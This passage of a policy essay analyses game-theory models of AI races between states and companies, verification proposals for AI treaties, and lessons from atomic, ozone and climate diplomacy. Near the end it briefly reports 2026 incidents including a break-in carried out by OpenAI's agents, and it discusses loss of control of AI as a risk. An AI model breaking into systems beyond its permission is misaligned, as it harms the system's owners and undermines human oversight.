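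Governments often emphasise both AI's potential and its dangers in the same speech. Such a speech can raise both p and V and leave the incentive to race unchanged. A government that takes the danger more seriously than it did in 2023 may therefore be no more willing to slow down.

Some researchers think that those racing to build AGI overestimate what the winner would gain. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give no state a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or block all of its missiles, so even a state far ahead could not safely invade a nuclear power.

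If he is right, falling behind is less dangerous than governments fear. In the game with risks of 6 and 12 percent, lowering L from 5 to 2 means a state needs to be only 50 percent confident, rather than 80 percent, that its rival will show restraint. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so a leader who wrongly expects AGI to decide the contest will still race.

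### Recent models of AI races

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a similar game, in which two countries with the same information choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risk exceeds the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding an existential risk that accumulates over time could create conditions for cooperation.

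Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful. They argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the game with risks of 6 and 12 percent, and not a prisoner's dilemma. If superintelligence gave its owner decisive military power, as supporters of racing assume, a race would also bring a high risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. A state that put survival first would therefore prefer mutual restraint. The argument depends on leaders accepting both the power and the risks, and a leader can easily believe that superintelligence would be powerful without believing that it might escape control.

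Agreement may also fail because one state is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. C is the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. When the states are equally capable, the race is winner-takes-all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the model gives the same three patterns as the simple game. Both states race if C is below about 1.6, both pause if it is above about 8.9, and either result is stable in between.

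The pattern changes if the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. At C = 2, the leader does best by pausing whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The lagging state does best by racing, because that is its only good chance of catching up. The two states agree about the danger and how bad it would be, yet one pauses and the other races. A lagging state's calls for restraint are therefore weak evidence that it would show restraint itself.

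Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would make a moratorium more plausible. Their main evidence about governments is Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and the new safety institutes. Trump has since rescinded the order, and later summit texts dropped the language about catastrophe. Two of the researchers, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

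Real races last for years, and rivals can react to each other along the way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this with two companies that can change speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The top speed of development is 1, and safety research advances at a slower steady rate, g. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

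Two patterns are possible. The companies can race forever, or they can "pace", with the leader waiting for safety research to catch up when it is not too far behind. Which pattern is stable depends on λ, a measure of the risk per unit of time from racing:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.
- Between these values, both are stable.

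Here α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A much smaller danger is then enough to restrain the companies, because they give up less growth by keeping pace with safety research.

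Secrecy, by contrast, makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a model may build a lead that its rival cannot erase by reacting later. In a version of the model with constant risk, the same α and β, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, pacing can continue if progress is hidden for up to about 0.09 units of time when λ is 0.6, and about 0.61 when λ is 0.9. A greater shared danger makes some secrecy tolerable, but the companies still race if the hidden period is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the hidden period.

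### What the simple game leaves out

Governments may estimate the risk differently. Suppose one state puts the risks at 6 and 20 percent, and the other puts them at 4 and 8 percent. The more worried state will hold back and the other will race. The worried state then ends up with a payoff of −11 by its own figures, even if its estimate was right.

Each state may also be unsure what the other believes. Suppose both estimate the risks at 6 and 12 percent, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other estimates them at 4 and 8 percent. A state with the lower estimates would race, so neither can be more than 70 percent sure that the other will hold back. Each would need to be 80 percent sure to hold back itself, so both race, although both would rather hold back together. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that countries need common knowledge of the risks, in which each knows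 that the other recognises them, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Public declarations could help create common knowledge, but only if governments believe them.

The more players there are, the harder it is to be sure that nobody will race. A state might hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure of this. If each of three rivals is independently 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all three do is 73 percent, which is below that threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

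Domestic politics can also change the stakes. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face an election every four years, which favours short-term decisions. A leader who gives a catastrophe half weight because it would probably come after they left office acts as if D were 50. With risks of 6 and 12 percent, racing alone is then worth 7 while mutual restraint is still worth 5, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Voters who fear AI could have the opposite effect by punishing a leader who races.

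### Whose version of restraint?

In the simple game, both states benefit equally from holding back, but a real limit would favour one of them. A freeze on training might preserve the American lead, while a fixed ceiling might let China catch up. The United States and China could therefore agree that both should hold back and still spend years arguing over which limit to adopt.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost all cooperation between states involves these two problems in turn. States must first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then enforce it. In his model, each of two states prefers a different deal and holds out until one concedes. They then cooperate, but either can cheat and profit until the other notices. Neither state cheats if, for each of them,

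rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is the time its rival needs to detect and respond to cheating, a is the gain from cheating, c is the loss from having no cooperation, and z is the state's own benefit from the deal.

With a = 2, c = 0.5 and r = 0.1 a year, two states that split a benefit of 1 equally can sustain the deal if the detection delay is no more than about 5.1 years. If one state gets 0.8 and the other 0.2, the delay must be under about 3.3 years, because the state with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat. If recognising the danger leads a government to see an unregulated race as more damaging, c rises and the agreement becomes easier to enforce.

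Caring about the future also makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it makes bargaining harder, because a state that expects to live with an agreement for longer has more to gain by holding out for better terms. If each state wants a 70–30 split of the benefit in its own favour, and they do not settle at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of 2.5 years when the discount rate r is 0.1 and 5 years when it is 0.05. Governments that think AI will shape the balance of power for generations therefore have reason to bargain especially hard. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours restraint, but the companies in their model do not have to negotiate its terms.

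Fearon also concludes that states have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect that nobody could enforce a deal. One of them may accept the other's terms with no intention of keeping them. Quick agreement on a summit declaration can therefore be a sign that the text will not matter much.

### Good compliance with shallow agreements

States keep most of their treaty promises, often without any threat of punishment. Some scholars concluded that enforcement matters little and that violations mostly come from unclear wording or a lack of administrative capacity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is high but reject that conclusion. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that made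 no cuts, and hears about as few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals do not make orchestras better, but the orchestras in her district may be playing easier music.

They compare musical difficulty to the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty to reduce tariffs by 5 percent needs only a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. The deepest treaty the countries can sustain reduces tariffs by about 37 percent and requires a threat to end cooperation permanently. Deeper agreements need stronger punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

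The same reasoning applies to the AI game. At risks of 6 and 20 percent with V = 10, the two states would comply fully with a treaty requiring restraint, but the treaty would change nothing. At risks of 4 and 8 percent, with V unchanged, a state gains 1 by cheating on a rival that holds back, so a modest penalty would suffice. If V rises to 20, the gain from cheating grows to 11, so governments that expect more from AI need heavier enforcement for the same limit.

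Downs and colleagues admit that they cannot easily measure what states really want, so they cannot settle the dispute directly. Unclear wording is also a problem in AI diplomacy, where governments have yet to define basic terms. But Downs and colleagues give a reason not to read too much into easy successes. The US-China incident channel, for example, does not require either side to give up a model it wants to build. If both governments used it faithfully, that would be good for safety but weak evidence that they would obey a limit on training.

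### When nobody knows where catastrophe begins

Experiments can test whether people cooperate when they all know a catastrophe threatens them. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play for money in groups of ten. They did not tell the students the game was about the climate, so the results could apply to other shared dangers.

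Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before playing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

Ten groups played each of four versions. In two versions, the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. In the other two, they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel set it after they had contributed. In one version of each kind, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20.

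| Threshold | Loss | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Known | Uncertain | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Uncertain | Known | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

With a known threshold, 18 of the 20 groups avoided catastrophe, and the other two failed because one student in each broke a pledge. With an uncertain threshold, all 20 groups failed. Sixteen contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80 percent. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made no significant difference.

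The students facing an uncertain threshold proposed and pledged more than the others but contributed only about half of what they had pledged. When the loss was known, 82 percent of them gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of students gave at least as much as they had pledged. Questionnaire answers suggest that many students used ambitious proposals to encourage others to give.

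The payoffs explain the collapse. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have given 135 chips, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by giving 15 chips, which cost €6. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip above 100 reduces the risk by one percentage point. Once the cheap chips have run out, a student pays €1 for a chip that returns €0.20 to them, €0.15 from the lower risk and the usual €0.05. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so each student wants the others to buy it.

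The amount of uncertainty matters too. If the students knew that the threshold lay between 145 and 155, each chip in that range would reduce the risk by ten percentage points and be worth €1.55 to its buyer, so the buyer would gain from the purchase. In a later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour changed sharply around the level of uncertainty at which contributing stops being worthwhile. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

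For AI, the results suggest that governments do not have to agree on how terrible a loss of control would be, and that it may matter more whether they know which capability or amount of computation would cause it. Nobody knows this, and the experts surveyed for the OECD could not agree on specific thresholds. A legal compute threshold gives governments a common number but does not fully solve the problem. The students with a known threshold kept their promises because falling slightly short would bring certain disaster, whereas a developer could slightly exceed a legal limit and probably nothing would happen.

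### Can students stand for states?

The groups in the experiment had the same money and rules and differed only in what they knew, so uncertainty about the threshold almost certainly caused the collapse in cooperation. Governments face the same conflict between the common interest and their own. Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel in 2009, when governments accepted a limit of 2°C on global warming and then pledged emissions cuts too small to meet it.

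The exact failure rates probably do not carry over to diplomacy. The students were equals who played once, while states differ greatly in power, negotiate for years and can punish each other. Repeated dealings could help states cooperate, though in Fearon's model they can also delay agreement. Purely self-interested students would be expected to give nothing when the threshold was uncertain, but these students gave almost eight chips each on average, perhaps out of fairness. A government that must answer to voters or generals may be less generous.

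The biggest difference is that AI may not have a threshold of this kind. The danger could grow gradually, or depend on how a particular developer trains and guards its systems. In that case, the race models describe the problem better than the experiment does. The experiment is most useful as evidence that people can sincerely agree on a goal, promise to meet it and still fall far short.

### What verification could change

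Verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is stable. In the earlier example of states that estimate the risks at 4 and 8 percent, a state gains 6 by racing secretly and 5 if both show restraint. If each state has a probability d of discovering a secret race early enough to join it on equal terms, a cheater gets −3 if it is discovered in time and 6 if it is not, or 6 − 9d on average. This average falls below the 5 from mutual restraint once d exceeds about 11 percent.

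With V = 20, the cheater gets 16 if it succeeds and 2 if its rival joins in. Cheating is then the better choice unless the chance of timely discovery exceeds about 79 percent. Monitoring that would deter cheating for a modest prize is therefore far too weak if governments expect AI to transform the world. Discovery also has to come early, because a state that learns of the race after its rival has won cannot respond.

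*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can check that others are doing the same. Researchers have proposed many verification methods but have seldom explained how to combine them to cover each other's weaknesses. The report sets out six layers of verification. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. How much a government can verify therefore depends partly on how much access its rival allows.

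The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what close verification might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

- It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
- Intelligence agencies would help to find existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them.
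- Governments would also restrict research on better training methods, because these could make a model more capable without more computation.

The ban would begin at a tenth of the computation at which the EU's special duties begin, so it would be a very deep agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense. Scher and colleagues believe it could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead and that sensitive information might leak.

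In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider the risk of leaks fundamental and place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI often work in the same way and are hard to separate, so inspectors could check compliance only with deep access to a country's military and economic secrets. A state might reasonably refuse such inspections even if it intended to keep its promises. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, to make military AI recognisable. Inspectors could then check compliance less intrusively, but the standards alone would not stop states from racing to build the most capable civilian model.

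## Earlier dangers that states recognised together

Governments were already arguing over how to inspect a dangerous technology in 1946, when the United States proposed to place atomic energy under an international authority. They later had similar arguments about the ozone layer and the climate. Each time, they first stated jointly that the danger existed. The first binding limit came two and a half years after the joint statement for ozone, more than five years after it for the climate and almost eighteen years after it for atomic weapons.

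### Atomic energy: agreement on the danger, dispute over the order

On 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that science had produced "means of destruction hitherto unknown", on which no country could keep a monopoly (Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders wanted a UN commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons, with inspections to protect states that complied. They also said that military and industrial uses of atomic energy depended largely on the same methods, a difficulty that now affects AI. They would share the industrial knowledge only once there were enforceable safeguards.

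The Soviet Union accepted the commission at a meeting in Moscow that December, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. It insisted that, on security matters, the commission answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN General Assembly set up the commission on 24 January 1946. Both future superpowers had therefore accepted a duty to act, the third of the five steps of agreement, within six months of Hiroshima.

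They could not agree on what to do first. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the supply of uranium. In his speech, the United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Under the plan, no state could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

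Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time. After that, they would discuss how to check compliance. Each plan favoured the country that proposed it, since Baruch's would have let inspectors survey Soviet uranium while America still had its bombs, and Gromyko's would have required America to give up its bombs in return for a promise.

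The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption.

A better sequence would probably not have saved the talks. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from Stalin's files, which show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. A scientific adviser had warned a month earlier that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification. But in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. American officials never considered concessions on the main plan, because they relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe.

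Stalin's approval of inspections is a reason to be cautious about similar offers on AI, since a government can accept verification in principle to win an argument. The episode also counts against the diplomat Greminger's suggestion in 2026 that shared perceptions of a threat may be enough for rivals to cooperate. He pointed to recent UN treaties on cybercrime and ocean conservation, but neither requires a great power to give up something it considers decisive in war.

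### The test ban: a limit that needed no inspectors

In 1963 the superpowers agreed on their first binding nuclear limit, which covered only some tests. Public concern about radioactive fallout had grown since the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, which the Nuclear Museum calls the worst radiological disaster in US history. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

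The negotiations began in 1958 and soon stalled over inspections, as Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. An international conference of experts had concluded that monitoring stations, with inspections if needed, could verify a ban on all tests. The Soviet Union still wanted a treaty first and a verification system later, as it had in 1946. In September 1961 the American and British leaders suggested banning only atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect without inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

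The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both superpowers keener to reduce tensions. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept two or three inspections under a nuclear test ban, but the Americans wanted more. In July 1963 he withdrew the offer and proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. The crisis had made the two governments more willing to sign, but they avoided their dispute over inspections without settling it. The treaty was much like a proposal Moscow had rejected a year before the crisis.

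The treaty did little to constrain the nuclear powers because they could test underground instead. President John F. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive underground testing programme and more money for weapons laboratories. Fallout dropped sharply, but Kimball and Boese note that this also reduced public pressure for further arms control. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

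U.S. Mission Geneva's *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (2012) describes the test ban as a precursor to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty did require inspections, but only of countries without nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states exempted themselves from inspections, which they had been unable to agree on in 1946.

### Ozone: controls within thirty months

In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. Governments jointly recognised the problem in the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. The convention refers to a "potentially harmful impact" on health and the environment (Centre for International Law, *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985). Governments promised to cooperate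 on research, share information, and adopt "appropriate" controls if they found that human activities were causing or likely to cause harm. They set no limit on any chemical, but agreed on a procedure for adding limits later.

Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the hole, and described their controls as precautionary. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), required countries to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989. They then had to cut consumption to 80 percent of 1986 levels from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998.

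Governments later tightened this schedule. The amended version, in PacLII's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), lowers the limit to 25 percent from 1994 and to zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. An unusual voting rule made tightening easier. If governments could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of their total consumption could impose deeper cuts on every member, even those that voted against them.

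Verification was modest. Each country reported its own production, imports and exports, and the original text left the procedure for dealing with violators to a later meeting. Trade rules gave countries a stronger reason to join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 to a non-member would count as consuming 100 tonnes, not 80. Non-members that met the limits and submitted data to prove it could be exempted from the import bans.

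The costs fell unevenly. The United States had banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, so, unlike some other countries, it could not make early cuts that way. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years. In the 1987 text, governments promised these countries help but did not create a fund, and many waited for firmer offers before joining. In 1990 governments agreed to create a fund paid for by richer countries. The amended preamble describes the amount needed as "predictable", and this predictability helped because donors knew roughly what they were agreeing to.

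Manufacturers also found substitutes for most uses of ozone-depleting chemicals. Some of these substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too. The ozone treaties show that an agreement that only recognises a danger can lead to strict limits if it includes a way to add them and complying becomes affordable.

### Climate: broad recognition and weaker limits

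Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. They agreed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, but set no binding cuts in emissions. As with ozone, they planned to add stricter rules later.

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries to reduce their combined greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Countries reported their emissions, and expert teams reviewed the figures. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent of it, in the next period.

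The Kyoto Protocol set no targets for developing countries. Five months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted them, and the United States never ratified the protocol. It took effect in 2005, almost thirteen years after the climate convention. Canada was far above its target when it withdrew in 2011. Because countries were free to leave, the penalty for missing a target could not make them meet it.

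The Paris Agreement of December 2015 included nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. Governments must submit targets and report on progress, but they have no legal duty to meet the targets, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish them. Even so, the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

Better climate science did not produce an agreement as strict as the Montreal Protocol. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and in 1992 the alternatives were expensive or unsuitable for many uses. Emissions cuts later became easier because solar and wind power became much cheaper, which had little to do with anyone becoming more convinced of the danger.

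### How AI compares

The table applies the same conditions to frontier AI, taking the Bletchley Declaration as the moment of joint recognition.

| Condition | Atomic weapons | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint recognition | November 1945 | March 1985 | May 1992 | November 2023 |
| First binding limit | Test ban, August 1963 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | None between the leading states |
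| Time between them | 17 years 9 months | 2 years 6 months | 5 years 7 months | No limit after 3 years 1 month (December 2026) |
| Verification | Detection from a distance | National reports, with trade bans on outsiders | National reports, reviewed by experts | Poor: no agreed method |
| Who bears the cost | Nuclear powers, but very little | Producers and users, with a delay and later aid for poorer countries | Rich countries under Kyoto, all under Paris | Poor: mainly the US and China, which both want to lead |
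| Substitutes | Underground tests | Other chemicals for most uses | Costly at first | Mixed: narrower AI systems can do some of the work |
| Shock or new science | Fallout and the Cuban missile crisis | Antarctic ozone hole | Gradually stronger evidence | Mixed: serious incidents in 2026, but disputes over their meaning |

AI does not meet any of the four conditions well. It has already gone longer without a binding limit than ozone-depleting chemicals did, though not as long as greenhouse gases did. But elapsed time is a poor guide, because AI models change far more in three years than CFCs or bombs did.

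A possible lesson from the test ban is to look for a measure that rivals can check without entering each other's laboratories. For AI, the closest equivalent might be a cap on very large data centres, because satellite images show buildings and power lines. However, the images do not show what runs inside, and a developer could spread its work over many smaller sites, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

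Controls on advanced chips, which few companies can make, could also play a role like that of the ozone trade rules. But the Montreal Protocol offered normal trade to countries outside the treaty if they met its limits, and American chip controls offer China no such bargain. They can slow China down, but in their present form they give it no reason to accept a safety rule.

### The argument that a crisis could open the way

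Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on AI governance may become possible only after an AI crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, they blame the deadlock on rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions, and disagreement over basic facts. They also point to the money and expertise of private companies. Industry estimates put worldwide investment by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026, while the British government initially committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute.

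In their account, a crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for opponents to block them. Lasting rules depend on whether people see the event as a shared threat, someone has the authority to act, suitable institutions already exist, and the main players still have reason to cooperate afterwards. They examine three cases in detail.

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** led to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and to stricter capital rules for banks. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could act quickly.
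- **WannaCry**, a piece of ransomware, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack produced very little international governance.
- **COVID-19** killed more than 7 million people by official counts and still did not lead to strong international rules. Governments argued over the virus's origin and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement.

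Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which supports their case better than WannaCry does. Governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents only five months later. But a duty to warn requires relatively little of governments. They did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

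The other evidence is weaker. Wilkinson and colleagues write that all major economies suffered bank failures in the financial crisis, but no large bank failed in Canada or China. They say WannaCry clarified what states must not do in cyberspace, but in a footnote they date the UN norms to 2015, two years before the attack. They also derived their conditions for success from the same cases they use to illustrate them, so those cases cannot test whether the conditions would predict the result of another crisis.

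### Preparing agreements before they are needed

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare now, because a crisis tends to speed up existing plans more than it creates new ones. Their recommendations include:

- draft treaties with agreed red lines, which governments could adapt to the crisis at hand;
- formal emergency roles for AI safety institutes, and joint teams of experts from allied countries;
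- emergency powers with fixed triggers and democratic oversight;
- ways to shut down or restrict a model quickly;
- private channels between governments, and better sharing of information by companies;
- joint investigations to establish what caused an incident;
- help for poorer countries, so that others do not simply impose rules on them.

Some proponents of a draft AI treaty take the 2016 agreement on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as their model. The United States led the drafting of that agreement, an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, years before enough governments supported it. But the protocol already had working systems for reporting and funding, and AI has nothing comparable.

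They also want governments to agree in advance on a draft's main obligations and, in general terms, on compliance, and to leave the hard questions of enforcement for later. This would make drafting easier, but enforcement and its timing divided the superpowers in 1946, and governments would have to settle those questions in a crisis, when they had the least time. The advice on investigation and emergency contacts is easier to follow because it does not depend on an agreed limit.

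### When a crisis hardens rivalry or comes too late

A crisis can also push rivals further apart. Hiroshima made the danger of atomic weapons unmistakable, and Stalin launched a crash programme to build them that same month. Wilkinson and colleagues list the attacks of September 2001 among the crises that increased cooperation, for example in financial monitoring, but the United States also went to war in Afghanistan less than a month later.

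The pandemic is probably the closer comparison for AI, because an AI disaster would often have an identifiable country of origin. If an American model crippled Chinese hospitals, China might demand shared limits or decide that it needed stronger models of its own. Wilkinson and colleagues accept much of this. They think a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if it harms all the major powers equally and has an undisputed cause, which narrows their argument considerably.

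The events of 2026, after the paper came out, fit a modest version of its argument. Models with strong hacking abilities and the break-in by OpenAI's agents preceded an incident channel between the United States and China, which, like the duty to warn after Chernobyl, required little of either government. They did not lead to a shared limit. These events are weak evidence of how states would respond to a larger crisis, because none of the 2026 incidents did damage on the scale of Chernobyl or the financial crash.

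Wilkinson and colleagues warn that opportunities to act close as attention moves on, so a government that starts drafting measures after a disaster may miss its chance. The worst AI dangers might leave no such opportunity, because people may be unable to regain control of an AI system after losing it. Governments could still repair the ozone layer after discovering the hole. A plan that relies on learning from a disaster works only if the disaster changes minds and people can still recover from it.

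### Limits of the comparison

Three well-known cases cannot show which condition matters most. Affordable substitutes, trade pressure, aid and a striking discovery all favoured agreement on ozone, so it is impossible to tell what would have happened without one of them. A different choice of cases could also change the conclusions. The 1972 ban on biological weapons would count as a success if judged only by whether governments adopted a binding treaty, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme in violation of it.

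Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled atomic weapons from the start. Private companies also made CFCs, but these were stable products that officials could define by chemical formula and measure by weight. A limit on AI would need frequent revision as training methods improve. Governments could revise it by vote, as the Montreal Protocol allows, instead of negotiating a new treaty each time. But the United States rejects international control of AI and would be unlikely to accept being outvoted.

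Perhaps the greatest difference is in the expected benefits. People wanted cold food and working sprays, and did not care which chemical provided them. With AI, the same ability often makes a model both dangerous and valuable. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender fix them or an attacker exploit them, and one that can do a scientist's work may help cure or cause disease. The leaders who met in November 1945 faced the same problem with atomic energy, but they hoped for cheap power and medical advances, not a machine that could do most kinds of work.
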